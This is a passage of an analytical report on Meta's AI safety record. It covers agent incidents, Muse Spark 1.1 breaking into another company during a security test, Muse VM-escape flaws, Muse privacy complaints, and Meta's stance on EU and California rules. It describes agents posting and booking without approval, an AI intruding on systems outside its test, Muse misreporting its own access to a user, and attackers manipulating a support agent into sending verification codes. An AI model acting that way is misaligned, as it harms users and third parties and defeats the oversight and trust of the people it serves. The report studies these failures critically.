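This case is awkward for the skeptics' position, because LeCun and Zuckerberg both expect ordinary engineering and incentives to deal with the harms AI causes now. Here the harm was familiar, and the staff Meta had assigned to it wrote down the wrong answer. More attention to loss of control would not have prevented that, but Meta's lack of attention to it did not help the company get the more immediate problem right.

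### Agents inside the company

Meta's agents have caused a different kind of trouble because they can take actions as well as answer questions. In March 2026 a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its reply there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the reply, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they weren't permitted to see.

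Mann used internal communications to break the story in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, and Meta confirmed it. The company rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. A spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026).

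According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, Meta also stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself. This is true, and the employee who followed the agent's advice could have checked it first. But the agent posted the advice on its own, without showing the engineer a draft, and the engineer could have caught the mistake by reviewing one. AlignmentCheck, the component of LlamaFirewall that compares an agent's actions with its user's request, is meant to flag this kind of action.

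Later that spring, an AI support agent let attackers into other people's Instagram accounts. *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026), a Chinese account of Meta's year with agents, reports that once Meta's system had judged that a request came from a normal location, the attackers told the agent that somebody had stolen the account and asked it to send the verification code to an email address they controlled. They took over as many as 20,225 accounts between 17 April and 31 May, including that of the Obama White House.

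*Green All the Way Down*, Tech Trenches' commentary on Meta's engineering culture, quotes the breach notice that Meta sent to Maine's attorney general. In it, Meta blamed a bug "in a separate code path". Because of the bug, the system did not check whether the address in the request matched the one on the account.

If Meta's explanation is right, this was a conventional software fault, and an ordinary web form with the same bug would also have sent the codes. The commentary blames Meta's priorities, arguing that the company tracked how fast the agent resolved requests but not whether it had verified the owner. Even if the bug was the whole cause, Meta had let an automated system hand over accounts without a second check, and it reportedly took six weeks to notice.

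Tina, drawing on a Reuters investigation, describes an internal Meta plan called Project OT ("organisation transformation") for agents to take over much of the routine work of thousands of employees. The most radical version would have cut some teams by 60%. Meta laid off about 10% of its staff on 20 May 2026 and moved about as many to new projects. Internal documents then recorded that agents had carried out destructive actions on a scale people could hardly have managed. Major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year, and the time staff spent on them rose by as much as 70%.

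The 40% figure needs a denominator. In June, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the number of code changes to the company's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or better features had risen only 36%. If these figures cover roughly the same systems and period as the incident count, then

incidents per code change: 1.40 ÷ 3.20 ≈ 0.44

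incidents per change that reached users: 1.40 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 1.03

Each code change was thus less than half as likely to cause a major incident as a year earlier, but the number of incidents per improvement that users received stayed about the same. Which ratio matters depends on what the extra code was for. If most of it was of little use, as Bosworth's figures suggest, Meta took on more risk for little benefit. The ratios also don't measure how bad each incident was, and the increase in time spent on repairs suggests that the average incident took longer to fix.

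Zuckerberg cancelled a second round of layoffs on the evening of 19 May, hours before the first round began. Reuters could not establish why, so the decision may not have been a retreat after these failures.

### Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into another company

In early August 2026, The Information reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta confirmed this, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026). The test was done by Irregular, the security firm that had supplied some of the hacking challenges in Meta's April report on Muse Spark. The affected company has not been named publicly.

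Irregular misconfigured a test environment that should have been sealed, connecting it to the public internet. Meta's model then found a flaw in another company's service, used it to get in and altered that company's internal environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Irregular discovered the breach and told Meta.

In Meta's first statement, quoted in Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*, a spokesperson said that a mistake by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". Irregular told Reuters that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Both statements may be accurate, but they leave out that the model chose the target and the method after the open connection made the intrusion possible.

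How badly that choice reflects on the model depends on what it knew. A model told to attack in a hacking test is following its instructions if it wrongly assumes everything it can reach is part of the exercise. Anthropic described such a case among its own incidents, in which a target's fictional name happened to match a real company's and Claude attacked the real company. A model that recognised a real business and carried on would be far more worrying. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the task's instructions, including the limits they set, and the model's written reasoning when it reached an outside system.

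The incident also raises the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model as quick to suspect a test as the original Muse Spark may also mistake real systems for a test. It is unknown whether that happened here, but if it did, training a model to behave well only when the stakes seem real would make the problem worse.

Muse Spark 1.1 failed almost completely on the test with several connected machines, but by Irregular's description, the real break-in required no great skill. A low score on such a demanding benchmark is decent evidence that a model cannot take over a well-defended network. It is weaker evidence that a model cannot break into the many companies that are not well defended.

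OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in the preceding weeks, naming the models and describing how the models got in. Meta confirmed its own incident only after a press report and postponed the details to a "full retrospective". OpenAI's was the more serious containment failure because its model found an unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet, while Meta's model had an open connection. Irregular said its error was the same one that caused Anthropic's incidents. Labs that depend on the same outside testing set-up also share its faults, which makes the testing a less independent check.

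### The Muse agent before its launch

On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and make payments for its user. Users connect it to their accounts, such as email, calendar, health and shopping. Meta had planned to release it in April. Vishal Shah, the vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had held it back to make it more secure, and that the extra work let it "hit the minimum bar" for public release (Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps*, 2026). A week after the launch, Zuckerberg also said that Meta had delayed the release for several months for safety and security reasons.

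The delay of several months is meaningful evidence in Meta's favor because it was expensive. Muse is central to Zuckerberg's plan to earn money from AI beyond advertising, and rivals were building similar products. Meta also built protections against real dangers. According to Meta (2026), every user gets a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud that keeps their agent and passwords separate from other users'. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

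Yet in the week of the launch, Meta employees testing Muse posted internally about serious flaws, according to Reuters, which saw the posts. When one tester asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it bypassed its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, adds that testers had seen Muse upload sensitive information without permission. Meta did not respond to Reuters' questions about these incidents. Other testers were delighted, including one who had let Muse arrange a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia.

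The posts are short, and Reuters' description doesn't make clear who could see the photos. Testing is also meant to find flaws before the public does. But the timing counts against Meta, because employees were still finding such flaws in the week it released the product to the public. Shah said, fairly, that no one could promise there would never be a mistake, but the standard he called a minimum evidently allowed mistakes with people's private photos.

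Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers found several ways to break out of a Muse virtual machine in the weeks before the launch, and that the matter went up to Zuckerberg. According to internal documents and an anonymous Meta source, at least one of these escapes would have let an ordinary user reach sensitive company databases. Several of the flaws were in Linux's virtualisation software, on which Muse runs, and one was related to a weakness that became public in July.

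Three Meta executives described the response in an internal post of 18 September. A "sudden spike" in reported escapes had led teams to start a security push on 27 August, less than two weeks before the public launch. They worked on it for a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after the launch. The engineers reduced the agents' access to Meta's systems and limited the network addresses that the agents' host machines could contact.

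Koebler points out that such a rush is fairly normal before a big launch. Meta found these holes itself, fixed them before release and now offers outside researchers $300,000 for finding another, the largest reward on its list. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. The anonymous source described "half-baked protections" that teams had rushed out to avoid delaying the launch, and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable.

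The source may be a disgruntled employee, and that breach is still only a prediction. But the two episodes show how much Meta was willing to give up for security at different times. It postponed the product in April, but in late August, with a launch close, it kept the date and made its engineers work weekends.

### Muse with the public

Within weeks of the launch, the Inc. columnist Jason Aten accused Muse of reading his private messages. He had been discussing the new iPhone with a podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app, and Muse suggested that the topic would make a good article. When he asked how it knew, it replied that it had seen incoming notifications on his Mac and had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that Muse was copying his message database and had reached row 187,462, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*.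 He confirmed that he had not granted the permission this should have required. David Singleton, of Meta's superintelligence division, responded with a series of posts that seemed to blame Aten.

How Muse got into the database remained unclear, but the incident shows that a user cannot find out what an agent has access to by asking it. A language model has no reliable information about its own permissions and will produce a plausible answer anyway.

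On 18 November, Reuters reported a larger set of complaints, drawn from more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. The Straits Times carried the report as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee was getting regular updates about fishing weather from Muse when it also sent him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never shared any bank account details with it and feared that the balances belonged to somebody else. Others received replies to questions they had never asked, and one reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

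Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called these "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, with details the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not determine whether the bank balances were real. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* adds that, according to Meta, some of the false reports contained invented Bitcoin balances, and employees test versions of Muse that the public does not have.

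Meta's explanation is plausible, since language models do invent specific numbers. Meta could easily check it by comparing the balances in the posts with its customers' records, and has a strong reason to, because a hallucination and a leak require different fixes. The assurance that the problem was over is more doubtful. In late September a member of the Muse team had described a similar user complaint as a temporary glitch resolved the same day, but the employee with the fishing updates wrote his post in November.

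The reports about Signal, an encrypted messaging app, are better supported, because outsiders reproduced the access. An employee had received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she had never connected the app to Muse. Reuters then worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. Muse read them from notifications on an Android phone, and through screenshots and Apple's tools for people with disabilities on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

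Signal encrypts messages in transit, but software with permission to view the screen can still read them once they are displayed. Users had granted Muse that permission during the initial setup, so Roberts could truthfully say that Muse reaches other apps only with explicit permission. But someone who allows an agent to see notifications may not realise that these include private messages from an app they chose for its secrecy, particularly when Meta also gives them a separate tool for choosing which apps to connect. Meta's reading of consent is legally convenient, but it is much too broad for an agent that acts unprompted.

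The best-documented fix came from Apple, the maker of the operating system. That same week, it closed the route on the Mac with an update that sharply restricts developers' use of the accessibility tools and adds permissions designed for agents. Google said it was considering changes to Android. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, who called the launch "technologically reckless", wants developers to have a standard way to block agents from their apps.

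Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide safety standards, citing Muse's protections and arguing that companies already need to earn their customers' trust. So far, customers have not punished Meta. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by November, and about a quarter of those who had set up an account used it every day. Most of them may have had no trouble with it, and two dozen complaints from staff cannot disprove that. But customers could hardly react to faults that Meta's employees had described only to one another, and Meta's terms of service make the user responsible for what the agent does.

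## Conduct toward regulators: the EU code and other commitments

Zuckerberg's view that each company should answer for its own safety also shows in Meta's dealings with governments. In July 2025 Meta became the only leading American AI lab to refuse every part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The fourth prediction was that a lab led by AI risk skeptics would resist outside commitments. But Meta has signed most of the voluntary ones on offer, which raises the question of how the ones it refused differ.

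### What the code requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Article 53 requires nearly all of them to prepare technical documentation, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model passed that threshold in 2024. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks and keep the models secure. They must also report serious incidents.

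The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't specify how. The newsletter *AISN 59 EU publishes general purpose AI code of practice* describes this as a problem for both developers and regulators. The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore had independent experts write a code, which it published on 10 July 2025. The transparency chapter supplies a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the code can demonstrate compliance by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes.

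Under the safety chapter, a company has to:

- write a safety framework with measurable levels of risk and send it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI
- assess each model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control
- test the model by up-to-date methods and, in most cases, have qualified independent evaluators test it too
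- continue with development or release only if the risks are acceptable by criteria set in advance
- protect the weights against thieves, including the company's own staff
- send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of its release
- watch for trouble after release and report serious incidents within fixed periods, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health

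If Meta had signed the safety chapter, it would have had to test for loss of control nine months before its own framework covered that risk.

### Kaplan's two claims

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes him as writing that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He didn't identify the uncertain passages or the excessive measures, so his claims have to be checked against the code and the Act.

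The claim about uncertainty has some merit, because lawyers have disagreed about the legal effect of signing. *AI Act*, by the French firm UGGC Avocats, predicted that signatories would benefit from a presumption of compliance, while *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, says the code does not confer one. The legislation supports the blog post. It reserves that presumption for companies that follow formal European standards, which did not yet exist. A signatory therefore makes detailed promises, some in vague terms such as "acceptable" risk, and the Commission can still find it in breach of the Act.

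But a company that refuses to sign has even less certainty. Under Article 55 it must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. The Commission had also announced that it would use the code as its benchmark, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Meta has the same vague duties as its rivals, but no agreed way to show that it has met them. Kaplan's complaint was a good reason to ask for a clearer code, but a poor reason to refuse to sign.

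On scope, the Commission says the code only helps companies meet duties they already have. That is true of some measures. For example, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets the number of days. Other measures are harder to find in the law. The code makes external testing the normal practice, whereas Article 55 requires adversarial testing without mentioning outside testers, and the Act's preamble mentions external testing only "as appropriate". On copyright, the Act requires a policy, but UGGC Avocats' list of the code's measures also includes a complaints service and steps to prevent a model from producing infringing content.

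In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The articles of the Act don't require this, so Kaplan was partly right that the code adds to the law, though "far beyond" is an exaggeration. But if the Commission now reads those additions into the law, they bind Meta too, and it gained little by refusing the code.

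### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

The list rules out some simple explanations for Meta's absence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed, although they did not enter AI out of fear of catastrophe either. So did Mistral, a French company known for open-weights models. Google signed even though it agreed with Kaplan, warning in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

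Signing the code is weak evidence of good conduct, though. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises three signatories for releasing new models in the EU without meaningful summaries of their training data. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of the summaries it had found a C for transparency. Meta, which did not sign the code, has published a summary disclosing that it trained on user data. On this duty, Meta looks much like the companies that signed.

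### Was the safety chapter the problem?

Kaplan's statement was mostly about business. He said Meta shared European companies' concerns that the rules would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Meta's earlier disputes with the EU were not about catastrophic risk either. In 2024 it signed an open letter that called European regulation inconsistent, and GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* found hints that the letter was really aimed at enforcement of data protection law. The code's copyright chapter was more directly awkward for Meta, because authors in California were suing it for training Llama on pirated copies of their books.

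Copyright cannot be the whole explanation, because a company could accept only the safety chapter, as xAI did. Meta didn't do this in 2025 and is still missing from the Commission's list. It may have had a particular difficulty with the safety chapter while its best models were open, because a developer can hardly monitor a model that strangers run on their own computers. The Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't remove this difficulty, since it does not apply to models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

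That difficulty has shrunk. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta intends to keep its flagship, Muse Wonder, proprietary, and that in October 2026 it released the weights of a less advanced model, Muse Spark Open. Meta can now monitor its flagship as the chapter requires, but it still hasn't signed. This makes it more likely that Meta objects to the Commission's detailed supervision than to any one subject in the code. But Meta has never explained its refusal chapter by chapter, so this is an inference.

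### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against model developers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*), whichever is higher. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion.

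The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents developers in the EU. One set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data, and the other concerned safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how labs stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but named none. Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether it was among them.

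On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' break-ins. It did not name Meta, although Virkkunen had listed Meta a month earlier among labs whose agents had caused loss-of-control incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. By early December 2026, no request to Meta under the AI Act or proceeding against it had become public.

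Kroet reported in 2025 that companies outside the code would face more inspections. But the only two companies publicly known to be facing extra questions so far both signed it. The questions probably have more to do with the companies' incidents than with their signing, and the Commission may have written to Meta without announcing it. There is also a legal dispute about whether the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that it does not, unless a model gets out and affects the EU market. Whether the break-in by Muse Spark 1.1 meets that condition depends partly on where the unnamed victim does business.

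Meta is also more exposed than most labs because a July 2026 amendment to the Act put the Commission in sole charge of AI systems that run on their maker's own models, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Meta AI inside Facebook and Instagram fits both descriptions. Draft rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

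The Commission has an open competition case about Meta's AI, but it concerns market power, not safety. In December 2025 the Commission began investigating a policy that keeps rival AI assistants off WhatsApp's business service, according to Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight*.

Meta's best evidence that it satisfies Article 55 without relying on the code is probably its 2026 framework and its preparedness reports. They cover three of the code's four dangers but do not treat manipulation as a separate category. Outside firms ran some of the tests. The larger gap is in who receives the evidence and when. A signatory reports to the AI Office by the time it releases a model, whereas Meta's framework sets no firm date for its public reports. A signatory also has deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Meta publicly confirmed its model's break-in only after a press report, though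 it may have told the Commission privately.

### Lobbying in California

Meta has fought similar requirements in the United States. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut down models under their control, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation led to a catastrophe.

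Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to the author of California's SB 1047 that the bill would discourage open-source releases because developers would be liable for uses they could not control. This was a serious objection, though making it meant conceding that nobody can take back an open model. LeCun attacked the bill as the product of unfounded fears about human extinction. In this case, his skepticism and Meta's commercial interest led to the same position. OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, while Anthropic decided after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

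A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Meta lobbied against it too, but after the signing a spokesman called it a positive step. SB 53 dropped the audits and the liability for catastrophes. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, report critical incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

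SB 53 took effect in January 2026, three months before Meta's revised framework, and the two have a lot in common. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold Meta adopted. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, and Meta added loss of control. The law's test is whether a model would "materially contribute" to mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage, and Meta's new test is whether the model is a material factor. Both include yearly updates and an anonymous reporting channel.

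Meta says it made the revision because its models had become more advanced, and it may be sincere. Its tests for loss of control also go into far more detail than the law requires. But California law would have required even a company with no interest in loss of control to address it in 2026. The new section is therefore weaker evidence that Meta changed its mind than it first appears. It more strongly suggests that even a modest law can change what such a lab puts in writing.

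The law's effect on timing is less clear. Meta published its full report on Muse Spark after releasing the model, but a shorter summary at launch could have met the legal requirement. The requirement also depends on how much computing power Meta used.

Meta has also spent money to influence who writes such laws. In August 2025 it set up a political committee in California to back candidates friendly to AI, and a month later it set up another for races in other states. By early 2026 it had committed about $65 million to the two. The spending shows that Meta wants less state regulation of AI, but not which rules it most opposes, because state legislatures also deal with data centres, privacy and chatbots for children. Meta's rivals fund political groups too. Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million to one that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards.

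### What Meta accepted

In July 2023 Meta and six other companies promised the White House that they would test models inside and outside the company before release, protect unreleased weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. In May 2024 Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to share safety research. The same month it made the Seoul commitments, which led to its framework. In September 2026 Meta and five other companies signed a non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

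Meta did agree to follow a different EU code, on marking AI-generated content, as its head of European public policy announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). This code has the same legal character as the one Meta refused. It is voluntary and helps companies demonstrate compliance with the Act but doesn't guarantee it, and companies that don't sign may face greater scrutiny (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty would have applied almost as well to this code.

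| Commitment or law | Meta's response | Legal force | New demands on Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises, 2023 | Signed | None | Few |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signed | None | A safety framework |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Lawsuits by the state | Audits, liability for catastrophes |
| EU code for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Refused | Benchmark for the AI Act | Loss-of-control tests, reports to the AI Office |
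| SB 53, 2025 | Opposed, later praised | Fines | Incident reports, yearly reviews |
| EU code on AI-generated content, 2026 | Signed | Compliance tool for the AI Act | Few |
| White House accord, 2026 | Signed | None | Outside auditor |

Meta appears to have resisted commitments when they demanded something new and a public authority could enforce them. It accepted new demands at Seoul, where nobody could enforce them. It also accepted the code on AI-generated content, which is tied to the AI Act, but it was already doing much of the work that code required, having announced its labelling policy in February 2024. Enforceability alone therefore does not explain which commitments Meta refused. Subject matter does not explain it either, since the Seoul commitments were about catastrophic risk.

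Seven cases are a small sample, and an eighth fits the pattern less neatly. When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain in November 2026, it agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, but it gives a regulator with real powers regular information about a troubled product. The ICO had spoken to Meta about its legal responsibilities before the launch, so Meta may have preferred cooperation to a dispute.

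Meta now does much of what the safety chapter of the EU code requires, so signing it would add less work than before. Zuckerberg calls independent evaluators "industry best practice". Meta could sign that chapter alone, as xAI did, but still has not, which suggests that the Commission's role matters more to it than the work involved.

### Zuckerberg's argument from incentives

Zuckerberg defended this position in general terms on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown. He argued that a lab doesn't need its competitors' agreement to act safely because it already has two reasons to do so. The first is that a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). The second is the "significant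 liability" a lab would face for harm (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). As an example, he cited Muse, which Meta had delayed without asking anyone else to wait.

Customers push companies to fix only the failures that they themselves suffer and notice. A person whose agent books the wrong flight will complain or switch to another agent. But when Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems, the victim wasn't a customer who could switch, and a scammer whose agent writes convincing messages has no reason to complain. Zuckerberg's definition of alignment also includes legal and safety limits, but the market rewards an agent for being helpful much more reliably than for respecting those limits.

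Liability is supposed to protect people outside the transaction, and it can be expensive. In 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, according to The Standard's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*. A bill of that size should make any company more careful. But the settlement came years after the conduct in question, and both apps remained enormously popular throughout. If the states were right, consumer demand did not prevent the harm.

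Liability also stops working when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Economists of law call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a precaution reduces the yearly probability of a disaster from *p* to *q*. The disaster would cost *H*, and the company can pay at most *A*. Then, per year,

value of the precaution to everyone: (*p* − *q*) × *H*

value to the company through lower liability: (*p* − *q*) × the smaller of *H* and *A*

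As an invented example, suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the company could pay only $1 trillion, and a precaution would cut the annual probability of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $50 billion a year to everyone but only $5 billion a year to the company. If it costs $20 billion a year, the company will skip it, even if courts work perfectly and every victim can prove the cause. Courts might not even survive a true catastrophe.

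Zuckerberg's own life and fortune are at stake too, so he has a reason to avoid catastrophe besides lawsuits. But that reason is only as strong as his estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely will spend little to prevent it, and if he is wrong, other people bear most of the loss.

Meta's conduct is hard to reconcile with the appeal to liability. The company opposed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue over the disasters for which ordinary liability is weakest. Its terms of service also make users responsible for what Muse does.

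Competition can also discourage caution. Virkkunen told journalists that some companies under pressure may release products they haven't tested enough. Zuckerberg acknowledged the same pressure in his August essay. The delay of Muse shows that one lab can delay one product by a few months, but it is only weak evidence that a lab would hold back its most capable model for a year while its rivals went ahead.

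He has a better case against Amodei's proposed remedy. Competitors who agree to slow down are restricting output, which antitrust law normally forbids, and Amodei had asked for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. This favors public rules over a private agreement among labs. Rules that apply to every lab, such as Article 55 of the AI Act, would reduce the disadvantage of being careful without requiring competitors to collude.
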